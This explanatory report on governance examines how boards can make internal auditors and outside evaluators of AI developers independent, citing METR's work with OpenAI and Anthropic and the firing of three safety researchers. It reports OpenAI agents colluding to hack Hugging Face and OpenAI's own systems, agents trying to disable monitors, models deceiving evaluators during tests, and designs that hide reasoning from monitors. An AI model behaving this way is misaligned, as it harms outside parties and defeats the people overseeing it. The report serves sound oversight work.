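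The signatories could settle some of this themselves by adopting a common rule that only a board committee may dismiss the head of the internal team. They agreed to meet regularly to set standards, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports. Congress could also make that rule law. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says that the FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, shares many of the accord's principles, such as strong internal risk management and corporate governance.

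The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives companies a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. According to Gomez and colleagues, Commitment 8 of the code requires a company that signs to give someone documented responsibility for assessing how well it identifies, reduces and monitors "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale harms from its most capable models. The results must go to the board or an equivalent body.

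Commitment 8 is more specific than the accord about what the assessment covers, and it gives the directors a claim to the results. But the company still decides who does the work and how to organise it. As Gomez and colleagues describe it, the commitment does not give the board control over the appointment, pay or dismissal of the person responsible. A company that relies on it should therefore add those powers to its own audit charter.

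Going public gives a developer another reason to have internal auditors, since investors want reliable accounts. Anyone checking a listed developer should look up whether its exchange requires an internal audit function, which risks the function must cover, and who may appoint, pay and dismiss its head. A team set up mainly to reassure investors may spend all its time on financial controls and never examine model test records.

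The head of audit at an AI developer can argue that a dangerous model is also a financial risk. Anthropic's 2026 share prospectus supports this argument. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, the prospectus warned that a catastrophic AI incident could cause more damage than the company could insure against. An audit committee that accepts this warning would struggle to justify leaving release testing out of the audit plan.

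### When AI systems do the auditing

Internal auditors at other companies already use AI, and Schuett suggests it could make up for some of the skills that auditors of AI developers lack. It could also let them check every record instead of a sample. Suppose 10 of a developer's 500 test records contain a serious error. An auditor who reads 25 records at random has about a 60% chance of missing all 10. An AI system can read all 500 and repeat this every night. Gomez and colleagues add that automatic checks would spare staff repeated requests for documents, though the developer would have to protect the large amounts of sensitive data the system collects.

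An AI system has no salary or career to worry about, but management can control it in other ways.

| Control over a human auditor | Equivalent control over an AI auditor |
|---|---|
| Appointing her | Choosing the model and deciding when to replace it |
| Approving her plan of work | Writing its instructions |
| Letting her see files | Setting its permissions and choosing its data |
| Grading her findings | Deciding which results trigger an alert |
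| Dismissing her | Switching it off |

At an AI developer, the engineers who run an AI auditing system will probably answer to the chief executive. One of them could add an instruction to ignore tests marked "exploratory", perhaps just to reduce false alarms. Anyone could then hide a bad result by marking the test that way. A human auditor might ask why so many tests had become exploratory, and could complain to the committee if nobody gave her a good answer, but the company can't count on an AI system to do either.

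An AI auditor's written instructions are easier to trace than a private conversation with a human auditor, because the company can keep every version. The head of internal audit should control the instructions and permissions, and the system should record any change in a log that engineers can't edit. The committee could then see who narrowed the system's work, and when. Without such a log, an AI auditor may be easier to influence than a human one.

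The choice of model also affects objectivity. A developer may want to use its best model to audit the tests of that same model, which would be like an auditor reviewing her own work. Schuett describes the concern that models might learn to deceive evaluators by behaving well only during tests. A model that could do this might also overlook the evidence when auditing itself. Even a model that doesn't deceive evaluators may miss its own errors in tests it helped write. Another company's model would be less likely to share those faults, but the developer would have to run it on its own computers to avoid sending secrets to a competitor.

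Gomez and colleagues warn of an "infinite regress", in which the automatic auditor needs an auditor, which needs another. In practice, the chain can stop with people who answer to the committee and check a sample of the system's work by hand. The sample should include records in which the system found nothing wrong, because checking only its alerts would not reveal what it missed. The head of internal audit could use one of the fifteen annual audits in the budget above to examine the AI system.

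## Using outside evaluators and protecting the staff who talk to them

An outside evaluator works for another organization, so it can give the board a second source of information. But management usually arranges the evaluation, and the results may pass through the same offices as every other safety report before reaching the directors.

Suppose an evaluator finds that a developer's monitoring system misses one in five attempts by an AI agent to disable it. The head of research chose the evaluator, gave it two weeks and receives the report first. He removes the figure because attackers could use it, and tells the committee that the evaluator "suggested several improvements". He may think this is a fair summary.

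The committee should ask who selected the evaluator, who pays it, who sets its scope of work, who receives its report first, who may remove passages, and who may end the contract. Management can reasonably have a say in most of this, since it knows which evaluators have the right skills. But the committee should receive the full report when management does, and only the committee should be able to end the contract early.

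### METR at OpenAI and Anthropic

Three arrangements that became public in 2026 show how much the answers can vary. All three involved the AI safety nonprofit METR, and two also involved a second one, Redwood Research.

| | OpenAI: Hugging Face investigation | OpenAI: monitoring pilot | Anthropic: embedded evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| People and time | Three people, six days | Two people, three weeks | Six people with staff-like access |
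| Who selects | OpenAI | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| Who pays | METR took no fee, but used about $400,000 of free credits | METR's policy is to take no fee | METR's policy is to take no fee |
| Scope | OpenAI set the dates | OpenAI's internal monitoring | Risks, incidents and safety practices |
| Who sees the report first | OpenAI, in a private version | Not stated in METR's summary | Not stated in press accounts |
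| Who may redact | OpenAI, for anything non-public | OpenAI removed some findings | Anthropic, within narrow categories |
| Who may end it | OpenAI, which invited the team for each visit | Not stated in METR's summary | Not stated in press accounts |

**The Hugging Face investigation.** In July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be working separately on hacking exercises found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to analyse the attack, but only the events of 7 to 13 July. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives an earlier official start date, 26 June, though nearly all the records the team read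 dated from 7 July or later.

The scope left out earlier incidents during training, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, and the company's investigation and repairs. The investigators could therefore describe what the agents did, but could not tell the directors whether managers had missed or ignored a warning. *Twenty House Democrats press OpenAI over fired safety researchers* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter from members of Congress that cites a New York Times report that two employees had warned executives months earlier about poor monitoring of new models during tests. Executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time.

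OpenAI first planned a two-day visit for the investigators, then invited them back twice after they pointed out problems with the data. They didn't get a more complete set of transcripts until the third visit. OpenAI deserves credit for responding, but less persistent investigators might have published conclusions based on the first set.

The team also could not run the main model involved, because OpenAI had restricted access to it after the attack. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks a thorough investigation needs the ability to run every model involved, complete transcripts and interviews with staff. The team had a few days to read over a thousand very long transcripts, so it relied heavily on AI to read them, mostly a model that had played a small part in the attack.

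METR's private report to OpenAI quoted the models' written reasoning more than 100 times, but OpenAI allowed only 30 such quotations in the public version. METR said OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions apart from the redactions METR noted. METR also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone after hearing OpenAI's comments. In a footnote, it admitted that fear of discouraging companies from inviting investigators had influenced its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stood by its conclusions.

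METR's investigation is good evidence about the agents but weak evidence about the managers. METR published findings that badly embarrassed OpenAI and was open about its own limits, so a commenter on the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, went too far in writing that it "cannot be called an independent report in any sense". But the commenter was right that OpenAI could refuse to invite METR next time, and METR evidently had this in mind.

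Directors should also be careful not to treat a mention of METR as evidence that METR verified a company's claims. In its own *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI says that METR and Redwood's work informed its analysis, and that it engaged outside advisers, such as the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims.

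In a monitoring pilot later in the year, one METR employee and one Redwood employee spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to catch misbehaving agents. They found several new weaknesses, according to METR's *Updates*, a list of its publications. METR said OpenAI redacted some of the findings METR could share, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times. It is sensible to hide an unrepaired weakness from the public, but the directors need to know about it, so a rule about public redactions should never apply to the committee's copy.

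In October Anthropic gave six embedded evaluators from METR company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR may object to them publicly without revealing the redacted information. These terms are much better than those METR had in the Hugging Face investigation.

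Anthropic is building three tiers of access for outside evaluators, with METR alone at the top. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier, where evaluators do narrow reviews and need the company's approval to publish. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after its current review. It is fair to start cautiously with an organisation the company doesn't know well, but this gives an evaluator that wants to move up a tier a reason to please the company. A board committee could remove some of that pressure by deciding promotions itself, using criteria it sets before the review starts.

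METR may not see customer data, legally privileged documents or model architectures, the designs that determine how models process information. These designs are valuable to competitors, but they also affect safety. Developers watch for misbehaviour partly by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down while working on a task. Some new designs might let models do more of that reasoning without writing it down. METR can measure how much a finished model's written reasoning reveals, but without access to designs it will struggle to warn the board that the next model will be harder to monitor. The committee could hire one technical adviser, under stricter confidentiality terms, solely to assess whether a new design would make models harder to monitor.

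If a company's lawyers commission every incident review, legal privilege may cover many of the most useful documents, and METR will not see them. The committee should receive a list of the documents the company withholds as privileged, with a one-line description of each.

### How much an outside audit can establish

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues (2026) propose four AI Assurance Levels to show how thorough an audit was. Without such levels, a company could describe both a week of testing and a year of close inspection as "independently audited".

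Level 1 is a time-limited audit of particular systems with limited access, much like the outside testing that developers already arrange. At levels 2 and 3, auditors see progressively more non-public information about both the company and its models, and take less of it on trust. At level 4, auditors check continuously, using methods meant to work even if the company is trying to deceive them.

By this standard, the Hugging Face investigation was near the bottom of the scale, because it was short and relied on data that OpenAI supplied. METR's access at Anthropic is deeper, but the company still runs the systems METR reads. A chief executive who wanted to hide a training run could have her staff keep it off the internal tools that the evaluators use, and six people with company laptops might never notice. To find the run, auditors would probably need to count the company's chips, compare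 their total use with the work on record, and ask about any large gap.

The committee should choose the level that suits its question. A few weeks of testing may be enough to tell whether a filter works, if the evaluators can test the released version. Finding out whether management is concealing a model requires something close to level 4.

### Dependence, secrecy and delay

Evaluators depend on the companies they assess, even when they charge nothing. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it should not need fees. According to its *Featured Research*, METR takes no payment for assessing developers' risks, though companies have given it access and free use of their models. It cannot buy that access elsewhere. Rumman Chowdhury, a former American science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", according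 to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*.

The same article describes a contract under which evaluators need a company's consent to publish confidential information. It also reports, from unnamed sources, that OpenAI and Anthropic were both still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. Dario Amodei had said evaluators should publish "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence". Anthropic said the report did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval rights over full reports. A committee should read the contract instead of relying on the companies' statements.

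Longer contracts would help, as would a promise to announce any early termination and let the evaluator publish its own explanation. Assessing several companies together may help even more. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) and gave METR access to their most capable internal models. If such an exercise were held regularly, a company that withdrew would have to explain why it left when its competitors stayed.

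Commercial evaluators raise a more familiar conflict of interest. Faculty, another of Anthropic's partners, belongs to the consulting firm Accenture. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that evaluators must be independent of the developer, for example by not holding its shares or receiving its funding. The committee should also ask what else an evaluator's parent company sells, or hopes to sell, to the developer.

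Companies fear that embedded evaluators will carry their secrets to competitors. According to The Indian Express, two measures under discussion are having company staff watch evaluators at work and barring an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The restriction on working for two companies seems reasonable, but supervision would spoil interviews, because an engineer will not criticise her manager in front of the manager's colleague. METR has asked for private interviews with staff. A company could supervise evaluators when they open sensitive files and let them interview staff in private.

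Evaluators can also protect secrets themselves. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, background checks, and training in which staff practise answering awkward questions. Only the researchers evaluating an unreleased model can see its outputs. Some risk remains despite these measures. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen an access key for public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had obtained nothing sensitive.

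Redactions need an independent check as well. METR (2026) reviewed the unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6, and assessed how much Anthropic had removed and whether its stated reasons were good. Readers can then learn whether a redaction hides a trade secret or an unwelcome result without seeing the redacted text.

Outside reviews can take months. METR published its reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report on 20 October and 5 November. If major models arrive about every 110 days, the figure Gomez and colleagues give, a review that takes more than two months may appear shortly before the next release. Embedded evaluators can follow events as they happen, but this helps only if they can tell someone what they find before publication. The contract should let them phone the committee's chair at any time.

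Jacob Krell, a security consultant quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, says six people cannot audit a frontier developer and will spend most of their time just keeping up. Anthropic had compared the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place permanently in large banks, but Krell points out that banks get whole teams. He is right that if METR doesn't mention a subject, that may only mean nobody looked at it. Evaluators should therefore list in their reports what they didn't examine, and the internal auditors can use that list when they draft their next plan.

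### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Outside evaluators learn much of what they know by talking to employees, so a company can weaken an evaluation without changing the contract. Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it. Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough.

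The three had argued inside the company against designs that would make models harder to monitor. Balesni had written a proposal for developers to jointly avoid such designs. According to the Hindustan Times article, he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, and shared a version without company secrets with Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood's chief scientist. Greenblatt also worked on the Hugging Face investigation under contract to METR.

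On 1 September, The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had used disappearing messages in Signal chats with Greenblatt. According to Balesni, the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt denies it. About a week later, OpenAI called the researchers into simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.

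On 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council. They denied leaking the story and said they had followed the norms of the time. They asked OpenAI to preserve its ability to monitor models, to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, and to keep its promise to embed outside evaluators. OpenAI's research leaders replied the next day that the dismissals "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out", as quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

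| Disputed point | The researchers | OpenAI | Records that could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason for dismissal | Korbak says he heard only that it was how he communicated with METR | They broke clear rules on sensitive information | Notes of the decision and the meetings |
| Whether secrets left the company | They say they never shared any | It found a significant breach of trust beyond what their letter describes | Messages and files on both sides |
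| Contact with Greenblatt | Balesni says OpenAI authorised him to discuss the proposal | It had not approved the use of Signal, though this was not the only reason | Written approvals; evidence from the director and executive |
| Wang's access to an executive's email | She opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it | It had no problem with the access itself | Access logs and requests to remove access |

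OpenAI's denial doesn't settle whether it fired the three employees over their dealings with evaluators, since a company can dismiss people for that without objecting to their opinions on safety. OpenAI told NPR that the three had broken its rules more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. This suggests that their dealings with evaluators were at least part of the case against them.

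The company may still be right, but the public evidence does not settle the dispute. It would be normal to fire someone for giving secret designs to an outsider, and disappearing messages destroy evidence that could show whether the sender did anything wrong. But the researchers say they received no written explanation of what they had mishandled, which makes the accusation almost impossible to answer. Korbak wrote that "talking to METR was my job" in a post reproduced in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

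Either way, the dismissal can frighten other staff. Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to talk to outside organisations. He has an interest in saying so, and his account is second-hand, but the fear would be reasonable. An employee who doesn't know which conversation led to Korbak's dismissal will find it safest not to talk to outsiders at all, so the next evaluator will learn less.

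Twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives, led by Greg Casar, wrote to Sam Altman on 29 October. They asked what the researchers had shared and with whom, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns. They also asked for a promise not to dismiss employees who share safety information, and requested answers by 13 November. The lawmakers called the three researchers "apparent whistleblowers", which goes further than the evidence allows. A letter from individual members cannot compel a company to answer.

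OpenAI's statement of 9 October refers to an internal investigation but does not mention any review by the Safety and Security Committee. The research leaders said they stood by the decision and did not want to debate it publicly. If the committee relied on their account, it would be asking the people who made the decision whether they had made it properly.

### How a board could judge such a case

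A committee cannot review every dismissal. It could limit its reviews to people who assess dangerous capabilities or who have worked with an outside evaluator in the past year, and follow a fixed procedure:

1. **Suspend first.** Managers who suspect a leak may cut off the employee's access immediately, on full pay, but must tell the committee's chair the same day and may not dismiss her yet.
2. **Exclude witnesses.** A director who discussed the disputed work with the employee gives evidence and does not vote. At OpenAI, this would apply to the board member with whom Balesni discussed his proposal.
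3. **Hire an investigator.** The committee chooses someone who does no work for management and who copies messages, approvals and access logs directly from the company's systems.
4. **Write down the accusation.** The company states what information the employee shared, with whom, when, and which rule this broke. She has a week to reply.
5. **Compare similar cases.** The investigator finds out how the company treated others who did the same thing.
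6. **Decide on the cause.** The committee asks whether the company would have dismissed her if she had never raised a concern or spoken to an evaluator.

The fifth step may be the most revealing. If 30 employees used disappearing messages with outsiders and the company punished only three, all of whom had argued for giving evaluators more access, the rule would look like a pretext. The company's explanation would be more convincing if it had also dismissed two salespeople who had never mentioned safety.

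The fourth step is harder when the case involves secret designs, because the company may not want to write down the information it says somebody leaked. A technical expert working for the investigator could read the disputed messages in a locked room and report only whether they contained a secret and whether a competitor could have used it. If the messages have disappeared, the investigator should say so and give more weight to the employee's approvals and the other side's copies.

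The evaluation must also continue during the investigation. Otherwise, a company could stop an awkward evaluation by accusing its contact person of a leak. The committee should name a replacement within a day or two and ask the evaluator whether it has lost access to anything.

Clear rules would prevent many of these disputes. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on similar risks, and that it lists the categories they must withhold. An engineer there can tell in advance whether a conversation is allowed. Korbak and colleagues wrote that OpenAI was still working out its policies during the Hugging Face investigation. A one-page rule should name the approved channels, the forbidden subjects and someone who can answer questions quickly, and should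 promise that nobody will face discipline for what they tell an evaluator within those limits.

### What the law adds

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious safety incidents at developers of the most powerful models. A developer may not punish these employees for reporting what they have reasonable cause to believe is a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53. A risk is catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

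The law protects reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, a person with authority over the employee, and certain colleagues who can investigate or correct the problem. It does not list private evaluators. Under this law, Korbak would have had a stronger claim for warning his manager about a catastrophic risk than for giving METR the same warning. An employee who wants to tell an evaluator about a danger therefore needs the company's written permission, or should first report the danger to someone on the list.

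If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. This rule resembles the sixth step above, but a court will usually apply it long after she has left.

SB 53 also requires large developers to provide an anonymous reporting process and to share the reports and the company's responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. The company need not share a report with an officer or director accused of wrongdoing in it, so it can withhold an accusation against the chief executive from him. Because quarterly updates could arrive after a launch, the committee should receive urgent reports immediately and the rest every month.

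The law does not require an outside audit. Large developers must describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but they can choose the extent of that use. The law also does not require anyone to send an evaluator's full report to the directors.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, focuses on published safety frameworks and on reporting serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. A developer could therefore inform the state before it informs its own directors. A board can prevent this by requiring the company to send the board's chair a copy of every incident report when it sends the report to the state.

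Two California bills concern auditors. SB 813, as its sponsor proposed it in 2025, would have the state designate private organisations to certify developers' safety practices, and would give certified developers some protection from lawsuits over harm. AB 1405, in its 2025 form, would create a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. Both bills deal more with who may audit than with who receives the findings. SB 813's legal protection could also make an auditor's job harder, because a client that needs its certificate to defend itself in court will object even more strongly to losing it.

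Illinois's SB 315 deals with annual audits, which would mean that management no longer decides whether to have an audit. If the company still chooses the auditor and reads the findings first, the directors could still receive a softened summary each year. A developer can prevent this without waiting for a legislature by requiring in the auditor's contract that the full report go to the committee's chair on the same day it goes to management.

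## Testing whether the independence is real

To find out whether the teams are independent in practice, somebody has to examine the records of past findings and arguments. An evaluator's contract can require a full report to the committee's chair, and a charter can give the directors every power over the head of audit, without changing how anyone at the company behaves. A director, a regulator or an outside auditor can examine the records using the same procedure, but the auditor will need the committee to order management to hand over the files.

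The committee should choose the tester and receive her report directly. She should copy the log of findings, the drafts and the related emails before anyone announces the test, because people clean up their files when they know one is coming.

### Seven steps

1. **Read the mandate and contracts.** The tester reads the charter, the terms of the head's job and bonus, and the contracts with outside evaluators. She then finds out who actually made each decision about the head's job last year. She also checks whether the directors are independent of the chief executive.
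2. **Trace findings.** She follows a sample of findings from the evaluator's or auditor's first note to the paper the directors read.
3. **Compare drafts with final versions.** She looks for changed figures, softer wording and missing recommendations, and asks who wanted each change. At Wells Fargo, this would have turned up the deleted line about dismissing 1% of staff.
4. **Count what happened to the findings.** She counts how many findings management overruled, left unrepaired past the due date or moved to a lower grade, and sorts them by the executive responsible.
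5. **Compare budget requests with grants.** She includes computing power and staff time as well as money.
6. **Interview current and former staff privately.**
7. **Reconstruct the last serious disagreement.** She finds the last time that audit or safety staff opposed something the chief executive wanted, and follows what happened to the decision and to the people who objected.

Most warning signs have an innocent explanation, which she should try to rule out before reporting them.

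| Step | Suggests independence | Suggests control | Innocent explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate and contracts | The committee used its powers last year, for example by changing a bonus | The committee approved everything management sent, or the mandate omits releases | The committee is new and has had little to decide |
| Tracing | Serious findings reach the directors on time, with the evidence | Findings stop at one executive's desk, or arrive after the launch | The author withdrew a finding after discovering her own mistake |
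| Drafts | Edits correct facts, and some make the report harsher | Edits nearly always soften the report, and nobody recorded why | The author writes alarming first drafts |
| Counts | Managers give written reasons, and the committee sees overdue repairs | One executive's findings are overdue or downgraded far more often than other people's | His department has the hardest problems |
| Budget | Refusals come with reasons and a list of the tests they rule out | Cuts fall on tests that could delay a launch | Every department got less than it wanted |
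| Interviews | Staff describe particular arguments that they won or lost | Staff describe subjects that nobody dares to raise | Several people are repeating one person's story |
| Last disagreement | Management gave something up, and the objector kept her influence | The objector lost staff, access or her job within a year | Her manager had recorded poor work before the dispute |

A refused budget request proves little by itself. The Internal Audit Foundation's *Internal Audit Is Being Asked to Do More With Less* (2026) reports that limited budgets and staff are a growing problem for audit functions. The tester should therefore compare departments. If evaluators received 55% of the computing power they requested while product teams received 90%, somebody should explain the gap, though the evaluators may simply have asked for more than they needed. The tester should also ask for the earliest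 version of the request, since the head of safety may have cut it to what she thought the chief executive would accept.

The tester should pick interviewees from payroll records, not from a list that management supplies, and include people who left in the past two years. The company should confirm in writing that confidentiality agreements don't prevent them from talking to her. Questions about events, such as "When did somebody last ask you to change a grade?", work better than questions about independence because they are harder to answer with a slogan.

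Junior staff may say the least about being pressured. Accounting Today's *Internal Auditors Confront Ethical Pressures* reports that 14% of staff auditors in Rittenberg's worldwide survey declined to say whether anyone had pressed them to change a finding, compared with 5% of heads of audit. A refusal could mean fear, caution or boredom, so the tester should treat it only as a reason to check that person's files.

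She should also ask about people other than the chief executive. Journal of Accountancy's *Internal Audit Objectivity* reports that Rittenberg and Miller's study traced some problems to ineffective audit committees and others to clashes with company lawyers. In the same article, Richard Chambers, then president of the IIA, said he would not call such pressure commonplace, but that it was "not that uncommon". One story about a clash with a company lawyer is therefore poor evidence that management controls the whole function.

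### Tracing twenty findings

Suppose a developer logged 200 audit and safety findings last year. Before opening any files, the tester defines an altered finding as one that somebody weakened or held back without recording new evidence. If she defined it later, she could adjust the definition to suit the people she had met. She draws 20 findings at random, traces each one to its conclusion, and finds none that meet the definition.

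This result is less reassuring than it sounds. If people had altered a share *p* of all findings, the chance of drawing 20 clean ones would be about (1 − *p*)²⁰. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest rate that the result leaves open at 95% confidence:

1 − 0.05^(1/20) = 13.9%

So people could have altered almost one finding in seven, and a sample of 20 could still miss it. The tester would need 59 clean traces to bring the limit below 5%. The formula assumes a very large log, and the limit is slightly lower for a small one. With only 200 findings, 20 clean traces put the limit at 26 altered findings, or 13%, and 51 clean traces bring it below 5%.

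Auditors usually look up these limits instead of calculating them. The figures below come from McGraw Hill's *Sample Evaluation Table for 5 Percent Risk of Overreliance*, which reprints a table from the American accounting profession's guide to sampling. They also assume a large log. The guide's 14.0% differs from the 13.9% above only because of rounding.

| Findings traced | Upper limit if none is altered | If one is | If three are |
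|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14.0% | 21.7% | 34.4% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 7.7% | 12.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% | 7.6% |

A random sample also gives every finding the same chance of being checked, although executives have much more reason to alter a few of them. Suppose only 12 of the 200 findings could have delayed a launch. A random draw of 20 would miss all 12 about 27% of the time. The tester should trace all 12 and sample the rest.

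### Three findings with lower grades

Suppose that 3 of the 20 findings dropped from "high" to "medium" before the report was final, and only "high" findings go to the committee. If all three count as altered, the upper limit on the share of altered findings is 34.4%. The same method gives a lower limit of about 4%, so the tester knows that findings are being altered but not how often.

For each change, she should first ask who proposed it, what new evidence they had, whether the author agreed, and how close the launch was. The answers might differ a lot.

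- An evaluator lowered her own grade after discovering that a broken test had caused the failure.
- The head of safety lowered a grade because engineers had repaired the fault and a second test confirmed it.
- The chief executive's chief of staff asked for a "more proportionate" grade nine days before a launch. The finding was that a filter worked badly in languages other than English, and nobody had produced new evidence.

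Only the finding about languages meets her definition, which lowers the upper limit to 21.7%. The repaired fault is still worth asking about, because the directors never learned that the company had nearly released it.

If the logging software keeps a history, she can learn more quickly by pulling every grade change for the year than by drawing another 20 findings. Say 24 of the 30 changes lowered the grade, and 15 of those came in the two weeks before a launch. The timing alone is weak evidence, because evaluators do much of their rechecking just before launches. But if 8 of the 9 reductions at other times were based on new evidence, and only 4 of the 15 before launches were, rechecking would not explain the difference.

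The directors should then read the original version of each unexplained finding and decide whether they would have wanted it before the launch. If so, the committee should take over approving any reduction that keeps a finding from reaching it.

### Findings and audits that never existed

Tracing the log cannot reveal a problem that nobody logged, so the tester should also start from the raw records of the evaluation software. She could draw 20 failed tests from them and check whether each led to a finding or a written reason for ignoring it.

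Another check is to compare an outside evaluator's findings with the company's log. If the evaluator found ten problems through its own work and only six were already in the log, the log may contain about 60% of the problems of that kind. This estimate is probably too high, because insiders and outsiders both tend to find the obvious problems.

Audits that never started are harder to detect, because an auditor who obeys an order to stay out of a high-risk area leaves no draft. The tester can compare the full list of processes worth auditing with the last three annual plans. She should also check early versions of those plans for audits that were removed before the committee saw them.

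After misconduct at a company, American prosecutors ask which audits would have caught it, whether those audits took place and what they found. Directors could usefully ask the same questions about each serious incident of the past year. For example, if an AI agent broke into somebody else's network during a test, they could ask which audit should have covered the agent's internet access and who left it off the plan.

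These tests will not reveal audits that nobody proposed. To find those, the tester has to ask the auditors what they would examine if no one could object.

### One refusal that management accepted

When management has accepted a refusal by the audit or safety team, that is better evidence of independence than an organisation chart. The chart can show the same reporting line to the board whether the team is independent or the chief executive controls everything.

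Suppose, hypothetically, that 90% of companies with independent functions have an organization chart showing that those functions report to the board, and that 80% of companies where the chief executive is in control have one too. If a tester initially thinks independence and control are equally likely, seeing such a chart should raise her estimate that the function is independent only from 50% to 53%.

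Suppose also that in the past two years, management accepted at least one refusal that meant giving up something valuable at 50% of the independent companies and 5% of the controlled ones. Finding one such refusal should raise her estimate that a company is independent from 50% to 91%. The exact figures matter less than the assumption that a controlling chief executive seldom accepts such a refusal from a subordinate.

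The tester has to check that the refusal blocked something management wanted to do. A chief executive who already wants to postpone a launch may be happy to let the head of safety take the credit. Messages from before the refusal should show that management wanted to go ahead, and the person who refused should still have her staff and access a year later.

If she finds no refusals, her estimate should fall, but only to about 34%, because there may have been nothing to refuse. If one launch in ten deserved a refusal, there would still be about a 28% chance that none of a developer's twelve launches did. A good evaluator may also persuade the engineers to repair a filter three weeks before the launch, which makes a refusal unnecessary. But it's also possible that there were no refusals because the staff had learned that objecting is pointless.

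To tell these apart, the tester should look for smaller signs of influence, such as launches delayed, limited to fewer customers or given an extra safeguard because somebody objected. If several models had known problems and she finds no refusals or changes like these, fear or indifference becomes a much more likely explanation.

### Two existing tests

**External quality assessment.** The Institute of Internal Auditors' standards require a qualified, independent assessor from outside the organisation to examine internal audit at least once every five years. The institute's *Quality Assessment Manual*, written for an earlier edition of the standards, describes the aim as judging whether internal audit conforms to the standards. The assessment is therefore a good way to check the charter, the reporting line and the quality of the auditors' work.

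The external quality assessment has gaps for an AI developer. It covers internal audit but not the safety team, so an assessor could approve the auditors without learning why an evaluator's finding disappeared. A developer that releases a major model about every 110 days would release about 16 between assessments. The head of audit, who selects the assessor under the rules described in Institute of Internal Auditors - Australia's *Selecting an External Quality Assessment (EQA) Assessor* (2025), might prefer a lenient one.

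The standards also allow a lighter version, in which the audit function assesses itself and an outsider validates the result. The Institute of Internal Auditors' *Elevate your internal audit quality and effectiveness with IIA Quality Services* describes a version that includes interviews with selected senior managers, who are unlikely to criticize management. A developer's committee should insist on the full assessment, be the one to approve the assessor, and have the assessor trace safety findings as well.

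**The Justice Department's questions.** When American prosecutors decide whether to charge a company, they consider its compliance programme, meaning the staff and procedures that are supposed to keep it within the law. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024) tells them to find out whether this is only a "paper program". Many of its questions transfer easily to a safety team:

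- How often do compliance staff meet directors, and do senior managers sit in?
- Who sets their pay, and how many of them have left?
- When has the company refused them resources, and on what grounds?
- Does anything limit or delay their access to data?
- Has the company stopped or modified a deal because of their concerns?
- Does the company spend far more on technology for finding business than on technology for finding risks?

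These questions are closer to daily practice than a conformance check, and the one about deals can identify refusals that were accepted. But there is no pass mark, and the questions on autonomy don't specify how many findings prosecutors should trace or call for a comparison of drafts. The questions also concern breaches of the law, so they might not cover a dangerous release that no law forbids.

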